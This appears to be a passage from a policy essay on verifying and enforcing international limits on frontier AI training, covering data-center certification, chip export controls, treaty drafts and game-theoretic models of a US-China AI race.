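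Pilots of larger systems are small so far. In *AI Verification is needed for the US &amp; China*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its test of network taps and repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing has fitted out racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make its results more informative than a developer's own demonstration.

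Harack and colleagues judge that rules on what data centers compute are unverifiable today but could be verifiable after five years of serious effort. Ansari is similarly cautious, citing a study that found the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits and destructive testing of hardware, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a forum post by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training now would probably require governments to shut data centers down and watch them with inspectors and satellites, but that better verification tools would let them reopen.

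### Where the equivalent of a port might be

| | Tanker | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses the border | The ship | A model or its answers |
| What a foreign government can inspect alone | The ship's tanks | Almost nothing inside the facility |
| What it can refuse | Entry to port | Sale of the model or service |
| What the owner can still do | Sail between open ports | Sell at home, work for the military or do research |

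A foreign government can therefore act only when someone tries to sell the product to it or its citizens, and it must rely on another party's report of how the data center operates.

The EU AI Act already applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union, wherever they trained them. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations pose systemic risk. Developers of those models must notify the European Commission, document the computing they used, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Commission can fine them or have a model withdrawn. It has no program for inspecting foreign data centers, but a certificate from such a program could serve as evidence that a developer meets the security requirement.

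Suppose a developer makes $4 billion a year in profit from foreign customers, and meeting the data-center standard costs it $1 billion a year. Once countries that account for more than a quarter of that profit require the standard, complying costs less than losing their customers. Each additional country that requires it increases what the developer would lose by not complying, as each additional port did for shipowners. A large market such as the European Union might by itself bring some developers close to that threshold.

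Developers can also give up a market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from Europe, citing uncertainty about regulation. A ban on a developer's services would also accomplish little if the developer publishes its model for anyone to download, as many Chinese companies do, because people abroad could still run it on their own computers.

Governments could buy AI services only from certified data centers, which would require no new restriction on private buyers. American agencies similarly require cloud providers to pass a security review called FedRAMP. Under a 2022 law, an agency must presume that a review completed for another agency is adequate, so one approval can help a provider sell to many agencies. If countries accepted each other's certifications in the same way, certification would become more valuable with each government that took part. But a government that wants an uncertified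 facility for its own military can exempt it.

Insurers and lenders probably wouldn't be the first to press data centers to get certified. An insurer loses money if a data center burns down, but usually not if the center trains a model that endangers people elsewhere. Lenders would have more reason to care once other governments could cut an uncertified center off from its customers, because the owner might then default. If lenders charged half a percentage point more on $10 billion of debt for that risk, the owner would pay an extra $50 million a year. This would add to the pressure from customers and regulators, though companies that can fund data centers from their own profits would feel it less.

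### How much frontier computing serves foreign customers

Public estimates show where AI chips are and who owns them, but no public dataset shows who uses each data center. A data center in Virginia may serve customers in Germany. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. In a chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data through August 2026, the two countries account for an even larger share, nearly all, of the estimated computing used to train the most capable models. Epoch AI also finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the beginning of 2024.

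Revenue gives a rough idea of foreign use. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each earn about half of their revenue outside the United States. The foreign share of their AI use may be different, and developers rarely publish how they divide their computing between serving customers and training and research. The table therefore shows results for an American developer under a range of assumptions.

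| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing that serves customers | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Share of that service that goes abroad | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Share of all computing that serves foreign customers | 12% | 25% | 42% |

On these assumptions, most of the computing serves domestic customers or the developer's own research. The range is wide because neither input is well known, and Chinese developers may depend less on foreign sales.

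The middle figure of 25% understates the pressure that foreign buyers could exert. Developers pay for training partly with revenue from abroad, and a company could lose half its sales even if only a quarter of its chips served foreign customers. But Epoch AI tentatively estimates that most AI computing power doesn't go to frontier AI, so a standard for every large data center would burden many facilities that have nothing to do with the most capable models. Exempting those facilities would leave unmonitored chips that somebody could divert to a secret training run.

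### Training without foreign customers

A tanker on an international route has to enter foreign ports, but a data center can train a model for a domestic market, an intelligence agency or its owner's own use without anyone's approval abroad. In the earlier example, a developer with no foreign profit would save $1 billion a year by ignoring the standard even if every other country required it, so there is no tipping point for such a developer. The EU AI Act doesn't solve this problem, because it exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

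The objection is especially strong for AI because so few countries matter. If the United States and China do nearly all frontier training, adoption by a hundred other countries cannot make up for either one's refusal. Both have large domestic markets and governments willing to pay for strategic technology. Unlike the shadow fleet, which relied on other countries to keep their ports open, a national AI program needs only its own government's support.

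Commercial pressure could still bring much of the industry under the standard. The five companies that own most of the chips sell worldwide, and they would find it awkward to run certified data centers for foreign customers and uncertified ones for domestic customers, since the same model often serves both. A standard that applied to a model's whole history would prevent companies from training it in an uncertified data center and then serving it from a certified one. A dedicated military program would remain outside the standard unless its government agreed to inspections.

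### Why exporters may prefer one standard to many

Harack and colleagues expect some companies to support shared verification tools because they want rules that work across jurisdictions. Saving money on duplicate audits is a weak reason, since a few million dollars hardly matters to the owner of a $10 billion facility. Protecting secrets may be a better one. If a model is worth $10 billion and each inspection has, for illustration, a 1% chance of leaking it, then separate inspections by ten countries carry an almost 10% chance of a leak and an expected loss of about $960 million. A single inspection that all ten accept reduces the expected loss to $100 million. Any company that fears theft therefore has reason to want fewer inspectors.

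Existing standards offer some support. In 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other card companies combined their separate security requirements for shops and payment firms into a single standard. A business that fails to meet it can be fined or lose the ability to accept cards, which is a commercial version of being turned away from a port. In *Racing to the Bottom?*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) studied 108 countries and found more adoption of ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard, in countries whose main export markets had adopted it.

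A card company wants shops to protect its customers' data because it suffers when thieves steal it. AI is harder in this respect because a company that rents a model cares about its own data but has little reason to ask whether the provider is training something dangerous in another building. Governments would have to create demand for such checks, and the American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Foreign regulators could accept those audits, but they would first need to know what the auditors had checked and how.

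Mutual recognition also tends to be weakest for the most sensitive products. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about thirty governments accept one another's security certificates for computer products. Until 2014 they recognized certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of scrutiny. They then lowered the limit to the second, except for products covered by jointly written requirements. China doesn't belong to the arrangement. An AI data center would need much closer scrutiny than the second level, and China and the United States would have to trust the same inspectors.

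## Shutting non-members out of chips and computing services

A government that refuses inspections can still train models for its own use, but it needs chips, which most countries have to import. Members of an AI treaty could sell chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud computing only to one another, much as members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading CFCs with non-members. The United States already denies many of these goods to Chinese companies, though it does so to stay ahead of China rather than to bring it into an agreement.

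### Treaty drafts that reserve chips for members

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify how each country regulates frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a registry of chips and later add random audits and features built into the chips. Belfield notes that AI chips have fewer suppliers than nuclear goods. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

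Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose more detailed terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a nonprofit that regards AI much smarter than people as a threat to human survival. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

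| | Between members | To non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally refused |
| Chipmaking equipment for AI chips | Only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips | Unrestricted | Only with authorization and tracking |
| Renting AI chips remotely | Allowed under monitoring | Allowed under monitoring, with a ban as an option |

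Unlike members of the Montreal Protocol, members of the AI agreement could not freely buy everything from one another. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw. Since the United States would sit on the council, it could block sales of ASML's chipmaking machines to China even after China had joined.

Some versions go beyond trade. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence, would let only members own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the prohibition on non-signatories, though they would not have to enforce it themselves. These measures could start with sanctions and escalate to cyberattacks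 and seizing or disabling hardware. A country might then join because it feared attack, which is a different mechanism from Montreal's.

*The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, builds on the same draft. It considers a regime in which only monitored data centers would receive new chips. This would exclude unmonitored data centers in member countries as well as abroad.

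### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply "significant" computing to companies from China or any other country under an American arms embargo.

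The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several buildings.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Data centers that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". An operator in Malaysia may therefore have to choose between its Chinese customers and its future supply of American chips.

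The excluded companies cannot end their exclusion by changing their behavior. Under Montreal's Article 4, a non-member that met the treaty's limits could trade as if it had joined. A Chinese developer that gave up frontier training would still be headquartered in China, so its suppliers would still need a license. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that issued the rule, says the rule is meant to close a way around existing restrictions. The announcement offers no access in return for restraint and places no limit on American developers. American controls can therefore provide evidence of how losing chips affects a country's developers, but not of whether the country would accept limits to get the chips back.

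### How much exclusion slows Chinese developers

Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take a year or more between models if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had hoped to finish its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the rule had been in force for only a week at the time.

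If Moonshot's forecast is right, the delay would help American companies but not decisively. When a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. With yearly releases, the average age rises to six months. Moonshot would fall about three months further behind, or more if each new model also improved less.

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. They are some months behind the best public American models and further behind the models that American companies have not released. Chinese developers got this far after four years of export controls, partly by getting more out of the chips they have. In late November, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and said that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

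### Why members might carry out the threat

A ban on selling chips to non-members most resembles Montreal's export ban, which made members give up customers. The loss depends on how scarce chips are. A manufacturer with more orders than it can fill loses little by refusing Chinese buyers, but it would lose more in a slump. Countries that rent out chips also lose business. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chips fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, which would help American developers if the rule caused it.

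The American record does not make the threat very credible. According to Baker McKenzie, in January 2026 the United States stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began to judge them case by case. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that enough chips remained for American buyers. Ten months later, the United States tightened the rules on remote access. A government considering a treaty might doubt that either an American restriction or an American promise to keep selling would last.

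Members that feared advanced AI would have a stronger reason to exclude outsiders. If they limited their own training but kept selling chips to a country that did not, they would give up their lead without removing the danger. MIRI argues that a single reckless project outside the agreement could undo the benefit of everyone else's caution. It also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members, whose firms could otherwise undercut members' firms by spending less on safety. The import ban is the closest parallel to Montreal's ban on refrigerators containing CFCs, since it protects domestic firms as well as the treaty's goal. But a government that regards frontier AI mainly as a profitable product gains little from refusing to supply an outsider.

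Members would also have to monitor the countries that stayed out. Suppose this costs $100 million a year for each outsider, and the members split the cost equally. With 20 members and 80 outsiders, each member pays $400 million a year. With 80 members and 20 outsiders, each pays $25 million. Joining is therefore most expensive for the first members and gets cheaper as membership grows. MIRI expects the United States and China to pay most of this cost at the start, but that helps only once both have joined.

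### Open routes and homemade chips

Each country that joined the ozone treaty closed another part of the market for CFC products to outsiders. Chips are different because an outsider needs only a few sellers. Suppose a country wants a million chips a year and none of the manufacturing countries will sell to it directly any more. Ten other countries could each resell or rent it up to 200,000 chips. Each chip it can't get costs it $10,000 a year, while joining the treaty would cost it $5 billion a year.

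If five of the ten join and stop supplying the outsider, the other five can still provide the million chips it needs, so it loses nothing. If eight join, it is 600,000 chips short and loses $6 billion a year, so it does better to join. Staying out starts to cost the outsider money only once more than half of the ten have joined, and the loss grows with each further member. This may be why the United States added five countries to its licensing rules at once.

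A country that makes some of its own chips can hold out longer:

| Chips it makes itself | Shortage if all ten routes close | When joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | After eight routes close |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | Only after all ten close |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | Never |

In the last row, full exclusion costs the country $4 billion a year, which is less than the $5 billion it would pay to join, so there is no tipping point however many others take part. China is the most likely to reach this position because it is trying to replicate every step of the supply chain, but matching TSMC is far harder than building a CFC factory.

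MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all belonged to the coalition, hardly any country outside it could produce state-of-the-art AI chips. Non-members' existing chips would also wear out or become obsolete within a few years. This argument is persuasive for countries such as Brazil or Saudi Arabia, but it assumes that the United States and China have already agreed. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. Trade exclusion could make a joint pause last longer by keeping third countries from overtaking its members, but it is much less likely to get the two countries to negotiate in the first place.

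### Rare earths and other means of retaliation

AI chips are worth far more than the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricted, so a trade war is a greater risk. An obvious way for China to respond would be to restrict its exports of rare earths. It is the leading producer of these metals, which manufacturers need for the strong magnets in motors, weapons and electronics.

China has used this power selectively so far, leaving itself room to do much more. On June 22, 2026, two weeks after the United States expanded its list of Chinese military companies, China imposed export controls on ten American firms, including the rare earth producer MP Materials (Kok, 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*). Shanghai Metals Market, in *China Hits Back*, judges the measure largely symbolic for China's magnet exports but expects it to raise costs and cause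 delays for American defense and rare earth projects.

The November rule drew another warning, with China's commerce ministry threatening countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect two days later, the day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), both leaders said relations should stay stable. But EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

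Retaliation matters more between two large powers than among many small ones. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model with two countries, linking trade to cooperation creates a coordination game only if each country values free trade with the other more than free riding. A government that values a lead in AI more than all its trade in chips and rare earths would keep racing even if the other side offered to stop.

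### What joining would bring

Montreal's members offered developing countries money and extra time to comply, as well as continued trade. MIRI's proposals similarly include access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, technical help, and a smaller share of the monitoring costs for poorer countries. They would also let members keep using AI chips under supervision, which *If Anyone Builds It* describes as a positive incentive to join.

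Joining could be a good deal for a country with few chips and no frontier developers, because it would gain computing power and give up only training runs that it could not afford anyway. China would give up much more. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train its V3 model, three times the limit in the MIRI draft. After joining, China could buy more chips but could use them mainly to run existing models and train small ones. Members of the Montreal Protocol could still make refrigerators by using a substitute for CFCs, but AI developers do not yet have a substitute that would let them train a frontier model within this limit.

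The two sides would also make their concessions at different times. China could stop a large training run within days, but the chips promised in return would arrive over years, and a future American government could cancel the deliveries. Letting China stockpile chips in advance would reassure it, but Scher and colleagues want to limit chip production so that no member can build up a stockpile and then withdraw.

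### Chips and models that cross the border anyway

Smuggling becomes more profitable as exclusion becomes more effective. If a chip costs $40,000 where sales are legal and $100,000 where they are not, a smuggler makes $60 million on a thousand chips before expenses. That many chips also matter militarily and commercially, because they are enough to break the limit in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. At the same rate, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days. Governments could probably find a data center with 10,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000.

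Remote access is easier to control because the chips stay in a country that can inspect them. The MIRI draft would let non-members keep renting chips under monitoring. This reduces the disadvantage of staying out, but it lets members see what outsiders are computing. The American rule does the opposite for Chinese companies, which gives them more reason to buy Chinese chips that no foreign inspector can see.

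Published weights are harder still to control, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ calculations and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models and propose to prohibit only modifications that take more than 10²³ calculations. An outsider would still need chips to run these models for many users, though far fewer than it took to train them.

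Distillation transfers some of a model's ability without access to its weights. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words), a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. A thousand accounts could each ask a thousand of the questions, so the company selling the answers might not notice. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that the practice could undercut American chip controls.

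American companies can defend themselves to some extent. The Business Times reports that increasingly effective safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have helped delay Z.AI's flagship model. The effect of these safeguards is hard to separate from that of the chip shortage, but if the report is right, a treaty that controlled chips but not access to models would miss an important route.

Smuggled or rented chips threaten a treaty more than distillation or published weights do. Distillation and published weights help outsiders catch up with the strongest existing models but are unlikely, on their own, to take them far beyond those models, whereas chips could. Any catching up sets back American policy, which aims to keep a lead. But treaty members that had agreed to stop at a certain level could tolerate outsiders reaching it, provided the outsiders couldn't go further.

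But the margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 1,000 smuggled chips could do in four years what 81,000 do today. Their draft therefore also restricts research, and would forbid members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or take part in it anywhere else.

### Spending leverage or saving it

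Supporters of export controls see access to chips as a strong source of bargaining power. Belfield proposes four institutions and makes this access the main incentive to join each one. MIRI warns that waiting will make it harder to exclude non-members, because hardware and algorithms will improve. Moonshot's forecast supports the case for bargaining power, since a company that expects its releases to slow by half would presumably value regaining access to chips.

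Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that developers are adapting to the limits on hardware. Its main example is DeepSeek, which used better memory management and synthetic data to build a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. It also mentions Huawei's Mate60 Pro, a phone that was released in 2023 despite American controls on 5G technology.

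The phone is a weak comparison because a phone needs one good processor, while a frontier training run needs thousands. DeepSeek is better evidence, but American developers can copy its methods and run them on more chips. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. The stronger objection is to the controls' future effects, since they give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia.

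The example of the ten routes shows how both views can be right at different times. There, exclusion can bring a country into the treaty only while the country makes fewer than 500,000 chips itself. Suppose it makes 200,000 now. If its output grows by 100,000 chips a year while it can still buy abroad, the threat of exclusion works for another three years. If being cut off raises that growth to 200,000 a year, exclusion works for only a year and a half.

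That seems to favor holding exclusion back as a threat, as Montreal's negotiators did when they announced bans years before most took effect. But China has watched the United States tighten its controls since 2022 and is building its own supply whatever the current rules allow. Selling it more chips would also let it train stronger models and stockpile chips. Whether easing controls would preserve leverage depends on how much access to foreign chips would slow Chinese chipmakers, which is hard to know when their government wants them to grow regardless.

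Leverage is also of little use without something to ask for in return. Ansari finds that international proposals to govern computing power remain at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. Talks have at least begun, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports on a September agreement between the two leaders. The United States could use that channel to offer chips in exchange for verified limits on training, but it would have to accept limits too. The November rule was not part of any such offer.

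## Does sharing a standard make restraint a coordination game?

Separate ballast tanks prevent most of a tanker's oily discharge by themselves, but a chip that reports what it computes doesn't stop its owner from training a model that other governments consider dangerous. The report only helps those governments find out. Even if every country adopted such chips, each would still have to decide whether to hold back.

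How much adoption settles depends on what the standard does:

| What the standard does | Effect of adopting it | Tanker equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals use, through location checks, attestation or inspections | Others are more likely to notice a forbidden training run | A meter that records oil discharges |
| Limits use from the start, for example by capping how many chips can work together | Large training runs become harder for everyone | Separate ballast tanks |
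| Limits use once governments agree, through shared licenses or flexible guarantees | None until governments agree on a limit | Separate tanks with a valve to the cargo tanks, open until governments agree to close it |

A built-in limit would come closest to the tanker standard, but engineers would have to choose it years before the chips went out of use. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after six years a training run just below the limit could produce what once took 729 times as much computing. Limits that governments can set later avoid this problem, but a country that adopts chips with such limits gives nothing up until governments turn them on, which is the hard decision.

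Adopting the chips could therefore be a coordination game while restraint remains a prisoners' dilemma. Similarly, joining a treaty can be a different game from solving the problem the treaty addresses.

### Two blocs and a reward for restraint

Suppose the United States and China each lead a bloc that either holds back or races. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the other bloc does.

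Now suppose both blocs adopt a chip standard that is worth 2 to each, perhaps because it makes chips cheaper or replaces separate audits. If they keep this benefit regardless of what they train, every payoff rises by 2. A bloc gets 5 if both hold back and 7 if it races alone, so it still races. A larger network effect would not change this, because it would raise the payoffs from racing and holding back equally.

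To change the decision, the benefit has to depend on restraint. Let both blocs receive an extra *n* only while both hold back:

| | Other bloc holds back | Other bloc races |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from holding back | 3 + n | 0 |
| Payoff from racing | 5 | 1 |

If n is greater than 2, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so this is a coordination game, and the blocs may still end up in the worse equilibrium, mutual racing. When n is 2.5, a bloc that is sure the other will hold back gets 5.5 by holding back too and 5 by racing. A bloc that thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2.75 from holding back and 3 from racing. Holding back is the better choice under those even odds, and so risk-dominant, only if n is greater than 3. A larger military or economic advantage from racing alone would raise that payoff above 5. If it rose to 8, n would have to exceed 5 for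 mutual restraint to be stable.

A bloc may also hope to cheat in secret and keep n. If the other bloc catches it with probability p, it expects 5 + (1 − p)n from cheating and 3 + n from restraint, so restraint is stable only if pn is greater than 2. At p = 0.5, n must exceed 4. At p = 0.3, the share of hidden data centers that governments found in the earlier inspection example, n must exceed about 6.7.

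Standards that reveal how chips are used can raise p and so reduce the reward needed for restraint. But if n is zero, no value of p is high enough to secure restraint, because a bloc that would race openly in this one-time choice has no reason to fear discovery.

### A limit that both governments switch on

Shared control over limits could solve the problem without any reward. Suppose every advanced chip in both blocs obeys a cap that takes effect only when both governments approve it, and neither can get around it afterward. Neither bloc can then race alone, which rules out the payoffs of 5 and 0. Each bloc gets 3 if both approve the cap and 1 otherwise, so neither can lose by approving. Similarly, a country can safely sign a treaty that binds nobody until enough others have signed.

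This is the best argument for building adjustable limits into chips before governments agree on what the limits should be. But it holds only if the cap covers nearly every chip in both blocs and neither government can lift it quickly, because a government that could lift it overnight could race alone again. Each bloc must also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, and a bloc that expected to win easily might not. Such controls would take years to develop and spread, so governments that want restraint sooner would need some other reason to hold back.

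### What the reward could be

Access to chips is the most obvious form of n, but both blocs have to receive n, and the United States doesn't need Chinese permission to buy Nvidia's chips. China might offer a secure supply of rare earths or better access to its market. Either bloc could also threaten to cut off existing trade, which has the same effect as offering something new if the other bloc believes the threat.

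The reward also has to stop when restraint stops. A government can cancel next month's chip deliveries, but it can't recover the chips it has already sent. Shared safety research is also a poor form of n, because a bloc keeps the results after it starts racing. Computing time in a jointly guarded data center would work better, because the owners could cut off access at once.

Each of these rewards also loses value as a bloc produces more for itself, and both governments are trying to reduce their dependence on each other.

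### Why small countries can't start the process

In the earlier model with ten countries, adoption could build until the rest gained by following. That can't happen with two blocs. The first to hold back gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1 until the other joins it. Smaller countries can't change that, however many there are, unless they can offer the second bloc something it wants or withhold something it needs. A third large developer would make little difference if it raced while the other two held back, because each of them would still face a rival that was free to pull ahead.

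Having few players does help, because two blocs can watch each other closely and respond directly, while Barrett doubts that large groups will punish a free rider. Suppose the blocs face the same choice every year, with n at zero, and each will race forever once the other has raced. If both hold back, each gets 3 every year. A bloc that races instead gets 5 once and 1 every year after that. Holding back is at least as good for a bloc that gives next year at least half as much weight as this year.

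That calculation assumes there will always be a next year in which to punish. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND research study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a one-time event. They define AGI as AI that can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. If one bloc develops it first and gains a decisive advantage, the other may never be able to retaliate.

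### When racing is dangerous for the racer

Many writers on AI reject the assumption that racing alone is worth 5. If a racing country is likely to lose control of what it builds, it endangers itself as well as everyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, therefore describes a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. This is another name for this kind of coordination game, also called a stag hunt after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

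*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out when this is true. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't. If q is the probability of disaster, building alone is worth

(1 − q)W − qD

This is negative once q is greater than the tipping probability, W/(W + D). If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the tipping probability is 50%. If disaster is 9 times as bad, it is 10%, and if disaster is 99 times as bad, it is 1%. When q is above the tipping probability, neither side wants to build if it is sure that the other won't. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the tipping probability, but it gives each side a strong reason to build if it thinks the other will.

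The same idea fits the two-bloc example. Suppose that if either bloc races, both face a danger that each values at *d*. Racing alone is now worth 5 − d, so mutual restraint is stable without any reward if d is greater than 2. As with n, restraint is risk-dominant only above 3. But danger differs from a reward in one important respect: a bloc that races in secret may keep n, but it can't escape the danger. When both are present, the condition for stable restraint becomes

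pn + d > 2

With a 50% chance of detection, a danger of d = 1 reduces the required reward from 4 to 2. Once d is above 2, restraint is stable without any reward. A standard that only reveals how chips are used may then be enough to bring about restraint, because each bloc would want to hold back if it were confident that the other was doing so. The forum post similarly concludes that verification and assurance are the hard part.

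### The RAND model of two countries

Abraham and colleagues reduce the disagreement to a single condition. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AGI. The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer the same harm, c, which represents misuse, loss of control or war.

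By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, the game is a prisoners' dilemma, and if it is less, a coordination game. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that the gain is 2:

| | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the normal path | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerating alone | 7 | 5 |
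| Staying on the normal path alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

A country unsure what its rival will do is safer accelerating even when c is 3, and this remains true until c exceeds 4.

Mutual acceleration remains stable in this model however high c is. Once one country accelerates, both bear the full cost, so the second country adds no danger by accelerating too. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because two reckless projects are more likely to cause a disaster than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that dropping it could change the countries' strategies. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), extends a race model to risks that accumulate and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

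Abraham and colleagues also analyze countries that earn something in each round before AGI arrives. A reward like n would fit here. When c is 1, accelerating alone is worth 1 more than cooperating if AGI arrives in that round. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, countries that have committed to a fixed path will cooperate if it earns them at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, cooperating has to earn them at least 1 more. A reward for restraint therefore has to grow as AGI gets closer, so a modest trade package that works now may not work later.

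### How beliefs about risk change the payoffs

Governments will act on the danger they perceive, and they may disagree about it. Suppose a disaster would cost each bloc 30. A government that puts the probability of disaster at 10% expects to lose 3, so it would hold back if it were sure the other would too. A government that puts the probability at 3% expects to lose 0.9. It would get 4.1 by racing alone and 3 if both held back, so it races. The more worried government can work this out, and it does better to race too, because holding back alone wouldn't remove the danger.

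A large enough reward n could make up for the difference in beliefs. The less worried government would hold back if n were above 1.1 when cheaters always got caught, or above 2.2 when they got caught half the time.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad states must think a disaster would be before they would pause. In their model, a safe victory is worth 1, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. Their formulas give two thresholds for a close race in which the better-placed state is fairly sure to win and the loser gets nothing. If states put the harm from a disaster below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to do what the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If the loser still gets 0.3 from its rival's safe victory, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

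A large lead can make the two states choose differently. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. It pauses once the loss from a disaster exceeds about 1.4, even if its rival races, because it is likely to win anyway. The state behind keeps racing until the loss reaches about 3.6, since cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races. A chip standard or trade package would have to offer the follower more than the leader.

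Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from disaster is rising, pointing to open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These show growing concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still believe that winning the race is safer than losing it. A leader's decision also depends on the value of winning, not just the probability of disaster, and leaders may value winning very highly. One reader of the LessWrong post objected that a leader could see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. That would raise W, and therefore the probability of disaster that the leader would accept.

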